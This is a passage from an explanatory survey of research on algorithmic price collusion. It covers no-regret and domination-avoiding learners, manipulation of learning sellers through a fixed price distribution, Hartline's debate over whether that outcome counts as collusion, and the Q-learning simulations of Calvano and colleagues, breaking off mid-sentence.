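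The sellers always split the buyers equally. The rounds at 10 bring each seller an average of 4.95 per round, and the rare rounds at 1000 bring another 4.95, for a total of 9.90. A seller that refuses to take part and fixes its own price earns less:

| Fixed price | From the rounds at 10 | From the rounds at 1000 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.05 | 6.98 | 0.08 | 7.06 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.10 | 5.05 |
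| 100 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 993 | 0.00 | 9.82 | 9.82 |
| 1000 | 0.00 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

As with the record 3, 3, 3, 8, no fixed price does well in both kinds of round. The best fixed price, about 993, nearly doubles the seller's profit in the high-price rounds but earns nothing in the low-price rounds, where the seller had earned half of its income.

The arrangement depends on the products being different. If the cheaper seller took every sale, a fixed price just under 10 would win every round and earn almost 10, which is more than 9.90. Under logit demand, a small cut wins only a few extra buyers. The best reply to a rival at 10 is about 8.05, which earns about 7.05 per round. The best reply to a rival at 1000 is about 7 lower and earns 992. Nisan and Zerah prove that the best reply to any rival price above 2 earns at least 1 less than that price, and because of this margin every fixed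 price earns less than the arrangement.

The theorem applies only when buyers have no outside option. In the benchmark market, practically all buyers would buy nothing at the price of 1000 used in the proof, and the proof offers no other price to use instead. The theorem therefore does not establish whether that market has any CCE with prices well above the competitive level.

### Two standard algorithms in the benchmark market

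Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard no-external-regret algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, in the benchmark market. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to the total each price would have earned so far and posts the price with the highest noisy total. Each pair of sellers chose among 15 prices for a million rounds, with a learning rate of 0.005.

Both pairs settled at the competitive price. In the same market, Calvano and colleagues had found that sellers using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, typically raised their profits about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

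These runs are weaker evidence than they look, because the simulated market had an outside option, unlike the market in the theorem. Prices may have fallen simply because the simulated market has no high-price CCE for the learners to reach. Nisan and Zerah's explanation for the result, however, applies with or without an outside option.

### Learners that abandon losing prices

Multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader do more than keep external regret low. Both are mean-based, a property that Braverman and colleagues defined in 2018. Let $\bar r_t(a)$ be the average profit that price $a$ would have earned in the rounds before $t$. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence $\gamma_t$ shrinking to zero such that

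$$\bar r_t(a') - \bar r_t(a) > \gamma_t \quad \text{implies} \quad \Pr(a_t = a) \le \gamma_t.$$

In words, the algorithm almost never plays an action whose average past payoff is clearly below that of another.

This property rules out some behaviour that is compatible with having no external regret. Suppose a seller in the small market of the first section faces a rival that keeps repeating the prices 3, 3, 3, 8. A seller that matches the rival in every round has no external regret, but only because it times its prices. A mean-based seller evaluates each price only by its average profit, and the best fixed price against this rival is 2, so it must give up both 3 and 8.

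Nisan and Zerah regard the mean-based condition as fragile, because small changes to an algorithm can break it. They replace it with a weaker one. Price $a$ is $\delta$-dominated up to round $t$ if some other price $a'$ would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds:

$$\bigl|\{\, s \le t : r^s(a) \ge r^s(a') \,\}\bigr| \le \delta t.$$

A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that in the long run it plays $\delta$-dominated actions in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of rounds. It may keep a price with a poor average, but it must drop one that has done worse than the same alternative in nearly every round.

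A steady price of 8 in the small market also fails this weaker test, because a price of 7 would have earned more in every round. Two domination-avoiding sellers therefore cannot keep their prices at 8, even if each would have punished the other for cutting its price.

### How high prices disappear one after another

Nisan and Zerah's main theorem is that if every player in a finite game uses a domination-avoiding learner, the learners play iteratively dominated actions in a vanishing fraction of rounds. An action is dominated if some other single action does better whatever the other players do. The iteratively dominated actions are those removed by deleting every dominated action, then repeating the comparison in the smaller game that remains until no more can be deleted.

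A small logit market makes the procedure concrete. Let there be no outside option, zero cost and $\mu = 1$, and let the sellers choose whole-number prices from 1 to 10. The competitive price with continuous prices is 2. For a seller at the highest remaining price, the case least favourable to undercutting is a rival that posts the same price, so it is enough to check that case:

| Price | Profit if the rival matches it | Profit from posting 1 less |
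| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.58 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 4.39 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

A price of 10 always earns less than a price of 9 would, so it is eliminated first. A price of 5 survives at this stage because it earns more than a price of 4 would against a rival that charges 10. Once all prices above 5 have been eliminated, 4 earns more than 5 against every remaining price. Elimination continues down to 3, where undercutting no longer raises profit.

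Prices that are too low drop out in the same way. Against a rival charging 1, a price of 1 earns 0.50 and a price of 2 earns 0.54, and the advantage of 2 is larger when the rival charges more. Only 2 and 3 are left. Both sellers charging 2 is a Nash equilibrium on this grid, and so is both charging 3.

The sellers do not have to work this out or know each other's profits. Once both have nearly stopped posting 10, the record contains few rounds in which 5 was a good reply. As more of the high prices drop out, 4 beats 5 in almost every round, and a domination-avoiding seller also stops posting 5.

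Nisan and Zerah prove that when two sellers have equal costs and qualities, and the price grid includes prices above and below the competitive price, only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price survive. This holds with or without an outside option. As the grid becomes finer, the limit falls to about one step in each direction. If the 15 prices in the simulations are evenly spaced from the competitive to the monopoly price, two steps cover a seventh of that distance, reaching a price of about 1.54.

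The theorem also rules out the equilibrium at 10 and 1000 for such learners, as long as the prices on the sellers' list are close enough together. The band extends two price steps on each side, so large gaps between prices make it too wide to be useful.

### Which algorithms qualify

Every mean-based learner is domination-avoiding. Mean-based learners include fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the record of its rivals' past actions. They also include the standard versions of multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and Exp3, a relative of multiplicative weights for sellers that see only their own profits. Those three require the number of rounds in advance. If that number is unknown, a seller can restart the algorithm from scratch in periods of doubling length, and Nisan and Zerah prove that all three remain domination-avoiding.

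Multiplicative weights often runs with a learning rate that falls over time, for example in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. This version is not mean-based, because early rounds count for more than late ones. The first 1 per cent of rounds carries about 10 per cent of the total weight, so a price that did well early can keep a high probability after its plain average has fallen behind. But the algorithm is still domination-avoiding, because a price that has lost to another in nearly every round gets a low probability despite a few early successes.

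Learners with no swap regret also qualify. A seller that keeps posting a price that loses almost every time could have gained by posting the better price each time it posted the worse one, and that missed gain is swap regret. Nisan and Zerah cite a 2019 result of Deng, Schneider and Sivan that no such learner can be mean-based, so the older class of mean-based learners left out the algorithms with the strongest guarantee.

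A learner with memory can also be domination-avoiding. Suppose a seller runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each pair of prices the two sellers might have posted in the previous round. If one price does worse than another in almost every round overall, it also does worse in almost every round that follows any frequently occurring pair. The copies for those pairs therefore drop it, and the other copies run too rarely to matter much. The same argument works for any memory that distinguishes a finite number of situations.

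Q-learning sellers in the well-known simulations also remember the last pair of prices, so their memory cannot explain why they collude. Nisan and Zerah attribute the collusion to foresight. Q-learning scores a price by its immediate profit plus the expected profit from the situation that follows. A seller can thus learn that a price cut leads to a price war, and keep its price high even though a lower one would have earned more in each past round considered separately. A domination-avoiding learner cannot keep its price high in that case. Nisan and Zerah call this the main limitation of the class of domination-avoiding learners, and expect "sufficiently clever" agents to fall outside it and be able to collude.

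### Where no price is dominated

This kind of guarantee rules out only dominated actions, so it rules out nothing when no action is dominated. This happens in the small market where prices are whole numbers from 0 to 8 and the lowest price takes every sale. Every price earns zero against a rival that posts 0, so no price is strictly better than another against every rival price. The same is true if 0 is removed, because all prices above 1 still earn nothing against a rival at 1, and 1 itself is a poor reply to a rival at 8.

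Domination-avoiding sellers can keep prices high in this market. Two sellers can repeat the prices 3, 3, 3, 8 as long as both stick to the cycle, with each switching to a standard domination-avoiding algorithm if the other departs. Compared with any given alternative, 3 does at least as well in at least a quarter of the cycle's rounds, and so does 8. After the first few cycles, neither price counts as dominated for small $\delta$, so the sellers count as domination-avoiding while charging an average of 4.25. These sellers are as contrived as the scripted learners of Maiti and colleagues, but the example shows that the guarantee depends on the form of demand as well as on the learner.

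Under logit demand, the higher-priced seller always keeps a few buyers, which breaks the ties. When the rival posts 10, a price of 990 earns strictly more than 1000, though both profits are far too small to represent in ordinary computer arithmetic. The formal result for the whole class relies on such differences, so with a wide range of prices it may have little bearing on what happens in any realistic number of rounds. The benchmark market avoids this problem because its prices are close together and the higher-priced seller keeps a substantial share.

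Mean-based learners do better in the all-or-nothing market because they react to average earnings. Suppose the lowest price is 1 and the rival posts 8 in some fraction of rounds. A price of 8 earns money only in those rounds, and a price of 7 would earn more in them. If the rival never posts 8, a price of 8 earns nothing and a price of 1 earns something. So some other price always has a higher average than 8, even though no single price is better in every case.

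In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner generalize this reasoning by proving that when all players in a finite game are mean-based, play converges with probability one to the correlated rationalizable actions. An action belongs to this set if it is a best reply to some distribution, possibly correlated, of the other players' actions within the set. These are the actions that survive the deletion procedure when each action may also be compared with random mixtures of others.

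The proof follows the deletion step by step. If a player's rivals have kept to some set of actions in nearly all past rounds, any action that is never a best reply to that set has an average payoff at least a fixed amount below that of some alternative. A mean-based player then almost stops using that action, which shrinks the set of actions its rivals face. The result holds with random noise in profits if the noise is bounded, independent across rounds and zero on average. It also holds when sellers enter at different times.

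The theorem's implications for prices depend on how many actions survive, and few do when sellers have equal costs. With all-or-nothing demand, only the lowest price survives on a suitable grid of prices above cost. With linear demand, at most two neighbouring prices survive, one on each side of the competitive price. With logit demand, every surviving price lies between the lowest and highest Nash prices on the grid. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner do not bound how far apart those two Nash prices can be, but Nisan and Zerah's band of two steps provides that bound.

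In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, every action is a best reply to some action by the opponent, so the theorem on mean-based learners rules out nothing either. Even in the logit example above, neither theorem determines whether the sellers end up at 2 or at 3, and the difference can matter to buyers when the grid is coarse.

### Experiments with sellers that see only their own profits

Convergence in the limit is of little use to buyers if it takes a million price changes. Many real sellers also see only what their own price earned, which researchers call bandit feedback. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner therefore tested four algorithms for this setting:

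- Epsilon-greedy usually posts the price with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible average profit for each price from its current beliefs and posts the price with the highest draw.
- Exp3 gives more probability to prices with higher estimated total profit. The version in these tests kept a fixed rate of random exploration.
- UCB, for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to the average profit of each price, larger for prices it has tried less, and posts the price with the highest sum.

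None of these algorithms is known to be mean-based in the form tested. A mean-based version of Exp3 exists, but it explores so much for so long that the researchers consider it impractical. The theorem therefore covers a version that sellers would probably not use, so the evidence for the versions they might use comes from the experiments.

Each pair of sellers chose among 21 prices for 250,000 rounds, and each experiment ran ten times. Demand was all-or-nothing, linear or logit, and the sellers were unequal in some of the linear and logit markets. Prices ended close to the Nash level for every pairing except two UCB sellers. When a UCB seller was paired with an epsilon-greedy one, prices ended only slightly above that level. In the linear market with equal sellers, Exp3 took about 50,000 rounds to get close to the Nash level, and Thompson sampling took fewer.

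When both sellers used UCB, their prices rose and fell erratically within each run instead of settling at a high level, and the average price differed widely between runs. UCB uses randomness only to break ties, and Hansen, Misra and Pai found in 2021 that two such sellers can start to explore prices in sync when their profits contain little noise. Each then tends to try a high price when its rival's price is also high, which makes high prices look better than they would if the rival priced independently.

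These high prices are not an example of learning toward a CCE. UCB has low regret when the profit from each price comes from a fixed distribution, but its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when the environment reacts to its choices, as a rival does. The frequencies with which two UCB sellers play each pair of prices therefore need not approach the CCE set.

In the linear market, UCB sellers charged less as their number grew, but ten of them still charged more than the Nash price. Replacing one UCB seller with a seller using a different algorithm lowered prices further. When ten sellers were split between UCB and Exp3, prices stayed high only when most of them used UCB.

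The other algorithms had more trouble when a second seller entered late. In a logit market, the first seller was alone for 50,000 rounds and learned to charge a high price. When the second seller arrived, the first began lowering its price at once, but with both Exp3 and Thompson sampling, the price had still not fully returned to the competitive level 200,000 rounds later. While alone, the first seller had learned that low prices earn little, and the probability it gave them could become so small that the computer treated it as zero. The theorem implies that such a bias eventually wears off for mean-based learners, but buyers may pay higher prices for 200,000 rounds or more in the meantime.

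### Gradient learners

Projected gradient ascent, another standard no-external-regret method, is not mean-based. A seller that uses it keeps a probability for each price. After every round, the seller computes what each price would have earned, adds a small multiple of that profit to the price's probability, and replaces the results with the nearest valid set of probabilities. The seller therefore needs to know or estimate the profit from prices it did not post.

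Ahunbay and Bichler describe where such sellers can end up in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*. Their semicoarse correlated equilibria are the slightly stricter version of CCE mentioned at the end of the last section. As in a CE, a seller may react to the price it was about to post, but it can use only two kinds of rule:

1. It chooses a set of prices. Whenever it is about to post one of them, it picks a price at random from outside the set instead.
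2. It arranges some prices in a circle. Whenever it is about to post one of them, it moves to one of that price's two neighbours, each with probability one half.

If the set in the first rule contains every price but one, the seller always posts the remaining price, so the rules include all the fixed prices that define a CCE. With a circle of two prices, such as 7 and 8, the seller posts each one whenever it would have posted the other. In general, it cannot replace 8 with 7 while keeping 7 unchanged, as a CE would allow.

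In the record 3, 3, 3, 8, exchanging 7 and 8 is enough to raise the seller's total profit from 8.5 to 11.5. The seller never posts 7, so the exchange changes only the round at 8. The exchange is less effective when a seller uses every price, because the seller gains when its price drops to just below its rival's but loses when its price rises to just above it.

This weakness explains why the results depend on the shape of demand. Ahunbay and Bichler study all-or-nothing markets with evenly spaced prices. If at least two sellers share the lowest cost and the profit from serving the whole market is strictly concave in price, as with linear demand, every semicoarse equilibrium puts all its probability on Nash outcomes. When demand is constant, profit rises linearly with price, and their proof requires three sellers with the lowest cost. With two sellers and constant demand, they computed a semicoarse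 equilibrium far from the Nash price.

In that last case, the spacing of the prices matters. When Ahunbay and Bichler made the grid finer at high prices, their computations suggested that only outcomes near the Nash price remain. Listing a price twice does not change which outcomes are CEs or CCEs, but it changes the direction a gradient learner moves, because the learner spreads probability over the entries on its list.

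Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, narrow the target further. They let a player choose any cost function $f$ over its mixed strategies, subject to mild technical conditions, and then replace each strategy $x$ with

$$\operatorname{prox}_f(x) \in \arg\min_{x'} \left\{ f(x') + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x' - x\rVert^2 \right\}.$$

The replacement balances a low value of $f$ against a short move. If $f$ is zero at one strategy and infinite everywhere else, the player always moves to that strategy, which gives external regret. Quadratic functions give the semicoarse rules. Proximal regret is the gain from the best replacement of this form. If it vanishes for every player, play approaches the set of proximal correlated equilibria. In games with finitely many actions, all of these equilibria are semicoarse.

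Cai and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient learning achieves this. After $T$ rounds, its proximal regret is at most $GD\sqrt{T}$ for every $f$ at once, where $D$ is the largest distance between two strategies and $G$ is the largest possible gradient. The classical bound on its external regret is the same. For a seller with 15 prices and a million rounds, the bound averages about half of one per cent of the largest possible profit per round.

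The proof tracks the minimum value of the expression in braces. Each step of the algorithm lowers that value in proportion to the regret from the round, apart from a small error. The value has a lower limit, so the regret cannot keep building up. The bound holds for each seller separately, whatever its rivals do, including what step sizes they use.

The theorems of Ahunbay and Bichler on Nash outcomes do not extend to logit demand, so semicoarse equilibria with high prices may exist there. The equilibrium at 10 and 1000 is not semicoarse if the sellers can also post 993. Neither seller posts 993 in that equilibrium, so a seller who swaps 993 and 1000 changes its price only in the rounds when it would have posted 1000, and the swap raises its average profit from 9.90 to 14.77.

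## A learning seller against a rival with a fixed spread of prices

When two standard learners set prices against each other, competition usually brings their prices down, but a learner can end up charging much more against a rival with a fixed spread of prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the first seller in a market installs any algorithm with no external regret, and the second seller then draws its price in every round from one fixed distribution. The second seller cannot punish a price cut because it never reacts to what the first seller does, yet both sellers still reach high prices and profit from them.

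### Why the learner ends up near the monopoly price

Suppose the market is the same as before, where one buyer will pay up to 1, costs are zero and the seller with the lower price makes the sale. The rival now draws its price from the equal revenue distribution behind the 2/e equilibrium. It posts the monopoly price of 1 in 37 per cent of rounds and otherwise posts a price between 0.37 and 1. In the 2/e equilibrium both sellers posted the same drawn price, but here the learner must choose its own price without knowing the rival's draw.

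As before, every fixed price $p$ in this range earns 0.37 per round. The rival makes the sale when its own draw is below $p$. With $B = 1/e$, it earns

$$\int_B^p x \cdot \frac{B}{x^2}\, dx = B \ln\frac{p}{B}.$$

| Learner's price | Learner's profit | Rival's profit | Average price buyers pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
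| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The learner earns the same at all of these prices, but the rival earns the most when the learner posts 0.99. If the rival moves a little probability towards the top of its range, a price just below 1 earns the learner slightly more than any other. On a grid of 100 prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found that every price from 0.36 to 0.98 ties as the learner's best reply, and that a tiny extra probability on 0.99 makes 0.98 the only best reply. A learner with no external regret must then post 0.98 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It sells in the 37 per cent of rounds when the rival's price is at the top, and the rival sells in the rest at an average price of about 0.58.

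The learner may take a long time to settle near the top price if the extra incentive is small. The share of rounds in which it posts another price is at most its regret per round divided by the profit it loses in each of those rounds. Suppose the rival makes every price except those closest to the top earn the learner at least 0.01 less, which costs the rival about 0.01 per round. For exponential weights with 100 prices and a million rounds, the standard bound on regret per round is about 0.0043, so the learner could still price away from the top in up to 43 per cent of rounds. After a hundred million rounds, the limit falls to about 4 per cent.

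### Proved and computed constants

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the figure of 2/e by computing the rival's best fixed distribution for grids of up to 200 prices. With $k$ prices, each seller earned about $(k-1)/(ek)$, so the average price approaches 2/e, or about 0.74, as the grid becomes finer. The researchers leave a proof for every grid as an open problem.

The theorems cover many more strategies but guarantee much less profit. In one, the rival draws its price uniformly from all prices. The learner does best by pricing at about 0.50, which wins half the time and earns an average of 0.25 per round. The rival wins when it draws a price below 0.50, and averages 0.125 per round. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is almost zero. The proof guarantees the rival only 6/625 per round, or just under 0.01, because it uses rough estimates that hold on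 any grid with at least 20 prices.

Another theorem shows that if the rival earns $c$ per round, whatever its strategy, the learner earns at least $c^2/8$. To earn $c$, the rival must post $c/2$ or more in at least a fraction $c/2$ of rounds. A fixed price of $c/2$ would win the learner at least half of the sales in those rounds, and a learner with no external regret cannot earn noticeably less than that price would. This bound is also very loose, since it guarantees the learner 0.002 per round against the uniform rival, but the learner actually earns 0.25.

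Together, the theorems imply that prices are high whenever the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing uniformly at random. The rival does not need to find the best distribution or understand that it faces a learner. But a rival that uses a standard learner usually earns less than this, because competition removes nearly all of its profit. The theorems therefore describe what happens to prices if the second seller does well, but they do not predict what it will do.

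The model has two sellers and constant demand. Each seller sees the other's full price distribution after every round, so the learner can calculate what any price would have earned. More learners would make high prices harder to sustain. The results of Collina and colleagues and Maiti and colleagues imply that three learners with no external regret would hold the average price to about 0.41, and two with no swap regret would hold it close to cost, whatever the other sellers do.

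Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend both theorems to logit demand without an outside option, for any level of price sensitivity $\mu$. However, the profits the theorems guarantee are evidence of supra-competitive prices only when $\mu$ is large. With zero costs and $\mu = 4$, for example, the competitive price is 0.50 and each seller earns 0.25 at that price, far more than the theorems guarantee.

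### Committing to an algorithm

The rival gains by committing to a fixed distribution of prices. In a Stackelberg game, a leader publicly commits to a strategy, which may be random, and a follower chooses the best reply. The leader's payoff from its best commitment is the Stackelberg value. In the pricing market, the rival can commit without an announcement. If it draws prices from the same distribution for long enough, the learner's record of past profits comes to reflect that distribution, and the learner replies to it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under a mild condition, a player can secure almost its Stackelberg value per round in this way against any learner with no external regret.

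The learner's owner also makes a commitment by leaving the algorithm running. The learner enters the market first, but the rival takes the leader's role in each round.

Without commitment, the rival would want to cut its price. When the learner posts 0.98, the rival could take every sale by posting 0.97 in every round. Against the learner's actual prices, this would raise the rival's profit from about 0.36 to 0.97, so its external regret is about 0.6 per round. The record of play is therefore not a CCE of the stage game, and so not a Nash equilibrium either. The rival doesn't undercut because the learner would respond by lowering its own price.

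The outcome can still be an equilibrium if each seller chooses an algorithm once and keeps it. Suppose each can choose between a learner with no swap regret and the fixed spread. With finely spaced prices, their profits per round are:

| First seller | Second seller | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner | Learner | near 0 | near 0 |
| Learner | Fixed spread | 0.37 | 0.37 |
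| Fixed spread | Learner | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fixed spread | Fixed spread | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If both use the fixed spread, a draw below 1 still earns 0.37 on average, but a draw of 1 can at best tie and earns 0.18, so the overall average falls to 0.30. Each seller therefore does best by choosing the option, learner or fixed spread, that the other did not. If both run learners, either can raise both sellers' profits by switching to the fixed spread.

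Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret and a suitable fixed distribution are in approximate Nash equilibrium, even if each seller can switch to any algorithm. Against a fixed distribution, the best strategy is to post the best reply in every round, and the learner falls short of that strategy's profit only by its regret. Deng and colleagues prove that no strategy earns more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with no swap regret, apart from an amount that vanishes over time. The fixed distribution already earns almost that value, so neither seller can gain much by switching.

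The learner's owner earns about as much as the competitor and has no better algorithm to switch to. According to Quanta Magazine, Collina and Arunachaleswaran at first thought the scenario had little to do with real markets, because they expected the owner to change algorithms after noticing that a competitor was profiting at its expense.

Threats would allow still higher prices. In another construction from the same paper, one seller undercuts the monopoly price by one step for about half of the rounds while the other stays at the monopoly price and sells nothing, and then they swap roles. If the waiting seller ever deviates, the other drops to the lowest price permanently. Each earns about half the monopoly profit. Under the fixed spread, which needs no punishment scheme, each earns 37 per cent, so together the sellers can still get about three quarters of the monopoly profit in this market.

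### Why external-regret learners are easier to exploit

A rival can sometimes do better than its Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour over time. Deng and colleagues show this with a small game that doesn't involve prices. The rival chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the rival's payoff, then the learner's, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
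| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, $\epsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the rival commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the rival loses 2. If the rival plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff isn't positive in any column.

Suppose the rival plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a mean-based learner such as multiplicative weights. In the first half, Left has the highest total payoff, so the learner plays it. In the second half, Left's total soon drops below 0, and the learner moves to Right, whose total is still 0. Middle now earns 1 per round, but its total starts that half at −500 and catches up only at the end. The rival collects 2 in almost every round of the second half, for an average of nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

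The learner has practically no external regret, because no single column would have earned it more than 0 in total. The rival has none either, since it would have earned the same by playing Bottom throughout. The record is therefore close to a coarse correlated equilibrium but not to a correlated equilibrium, because the learner could have gained nearly 500 by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

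A learner with no swap regret avoids this trap because it judges Right only by the rounds in which it played Right. Middle was better in those rounds, so the learner moves to Middle long before the game ends. Deng and colleagues prove the general result in the same way, by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the learner's action must be close to a best reply to the rival's average behaviour, so the rival earns at most about its Stackelberg value there. Hartline adds that this protection can be slow to take effect, since in some games the rival gains a large multiple of the learner's remaining swap regret, and that it can fail when players have private information, unless the learner meets a stronger condition.

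*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which a rival can earn substantially more than its Stackelberg value. That game can be very unlike a market, since the construction gives the rival $2^{15}$, or 32,768, actions when the learner has 15. In simple games, low external regret can be enough to protect the learner. Deng and colleagues show that the Stackelberg value remains the limit on what the rival can earn when the learner has only two actions, or when one player's gain is always the other's loss. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* cites a 2024 result by Kumar and colleagues that nobody can manipulate gradient learners in repeated first-price auctions, although such learners can have swap regret.

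But sellers can use this kind of manipulation to raise prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market with imperfect price competition in which one seller leads a mean-based learner to supra-competitive prices for a constant fraction of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any CE, even though demand never changes and neither has private information about buyers. Both sellers have vanishing external regret, so their joint play approaches the CCE set. This is a clearer case of learning toward a high-price CCE than the fixed spread, although only one seller has to be a standard learner.

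In the all-or-nothing market with constant demand, changing tactics over time gains the rival nothing beyond its Stackelberg value, even if the learner has only the external-regret guarantee. Let $u$ be the learner's average profit and $x$ the rival's price in a randomly chosen round. Having no external regret means that $p \Pr(x > p) \le u$ for every fixed price $p$, up to a vanishing error. The sellers' joint profit is the lower of their two prices, which is at most $x$, so by the integral used for the 2/e equilibrium,

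$$u + \text{rival's profit} \le \mathbb{E}[x] \le u\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{u}\right).$$

The rival therefore earns at most $u \ln(1/u)$, which is never more than 1/e, whereas Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only an upper bound of about 0.9 for such learners. When prices are finely spaced, the fixed spread is thus the rival's best strategy against any learner with no external regret, and the equilibrium in the choice of algorithms does not depend on swap regret in this market.

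A fixed spread is also much easier to find than a good sequence of tactics. Known methods efficiently compute the best commitment in a two-player game. Deng and colleagues described the best sequence against a mean-based learner as the solution to a control problem, but they did not know how to solve it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that planning a sequence against a given learner can be computationally hard.

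### Is it collusion?

Many economists reserve "collusion" for schemes of reward and punishment, partly to separate it from high prices that arise because sellers fail to maximise their profits. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that their equilibrium fits neither description, because the rival cannot threaten anyone, the learner only pursues its own profit, and neither seller could earn noticeably more by switching algorithms. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include such cases.

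In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (February 2026), Hartline replied that the prices are non-competitive but the sellers are not colluding. He argues that collusion requires both parties to be complicit, so each must have had a reasonable way not to collude. The learner has no such alternative. Since the rival's price distribution never changes, the learner's chance of a sale at each price is the same in every round, and any good pricing algorithm should find the most profitable price. If that counted as collusion, a seller could be guilty simply for competing well.

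On this view, only the rival behaves non-competitively. Hartline rejects the argument that being a best reply in the repeated game makes the rival's strategy reasonable. Repeated games have many equilibria, with or without threats, that are not equilibria of the stage game, and he counts none of them as competitive. He thinks optimising over the whole repeated game is exactly what regulators need to restrain.

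Hartline's argument about the learner is persuasive, especially because the learner may be the no-swap-regret kind he recommends to all sellers. But the rival's restraint may have something in common with collusion. The rival avoids undercutting because the learner would respond with lower prices, so the learner's response works like a deterrent. However, the learner lowers its price only as far as its own profit requires, whereas a seller in a price war gives up profit to hurt the other. If tacit collusion means that rivals adjust to each other, the case is borderline, because the rival may choose its price distribution with the learner in mind but never adjusts it once play begins.

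The dispute is about the definition of collusion. Hartline does not contest the theorem, and he agrees that regulators should prevent the outcome. The definition matters mainly for deciding who is responsible. If the outcome is collusion, both sellers take part in it; otherwise, a regulator has a complaint only against the seller with the fixed spread.

Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that naively sets prices without optimising. The naive seller can harm buyers more. If it always posts a price of 1, it sells nothing, but the learner settles at 0.99 and buyers pay that price, compared with about 0.73 when the rival uses its most profitable spread. Hartline concludes that regulation must cover both kinds of seller to keep prices competitive, and that this may be difficult in practice. Roth made a similar point to Quanta Magazine,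 saying "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb" and adding that this has not historically been illegal.

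## Q-learning and other trial-and-error sellers in simulation

Q-learning sellers weigh future profits as well as immediate ones, so the limits on domination-avoiding sellers do not apply to them. In simulations, they usually end up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers disagree about whether threats keep these prices high and whether the same could happen in a real market.

### How Q-learning works

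A Q-learning seller keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every situation $s$ and every price $a$. In the standard version, the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers posted in the previous round, so the seller remembers only one round. The entry estimates the total profit from posting $a$ now and pricing as well as possible from then on, where each round of delay multiplies the value of a profit by a discount factor $\delta$. Suppose the seller earns $\pi$ and the situation changes from $s$ to $s'$. The seller then updates a single entry:

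$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The seller usually posts the price with the highest entry for the current situation, and sometimes explores by posting a random price.

In the small market where one buyer pays up to 8, suppose $\delta = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.15$. If both sellers post 8 forever, each earns 4 per round, for a total value of 4/0.05 = 80. Suppose one seller's table also lists 80 as the value of posting 7. The seller tries 7 and earns 7, but this starts a price war in which it expects to earn 1 per round, for a total value of 20. The new estimate of the value of posting 7 is 7 + 0.95 × 20 = 26, so the table entry falls to 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 26 = 71.9, and the seller now prefers 8. A learner that compared only profits within the round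 would have preferred 7, because posting 7 earned 7 and posting 8 would have earned 4.

Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning seller in an unchanging environment eventually finds the best strategy. Two such sellers keep changing each other's environment, and no general theorem establishes where they end up. They also have no regret guarantee. Hartline proves that for every deterministic algorithm, some sequence of payoffs keeps its regret per round from ever shrinking, and a Q-learning seller becomes deterministic once it stops exploring. The play of two Q-learning sellers is therefore not guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

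### Two Q-learning sellers in the benchmark market

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported the experiment that started most of this literature. The experiment used the benchmark logit market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each seller chose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, so its table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries.

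The sellers began by pricing at random and explored less and less. In the main experiment, the probability of a random price in round $t$ was $e^{-\beta t}$ with $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, which is about 14 per cent after 500,000 rounds. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. This took between about 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on the amount of exploration. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

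They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

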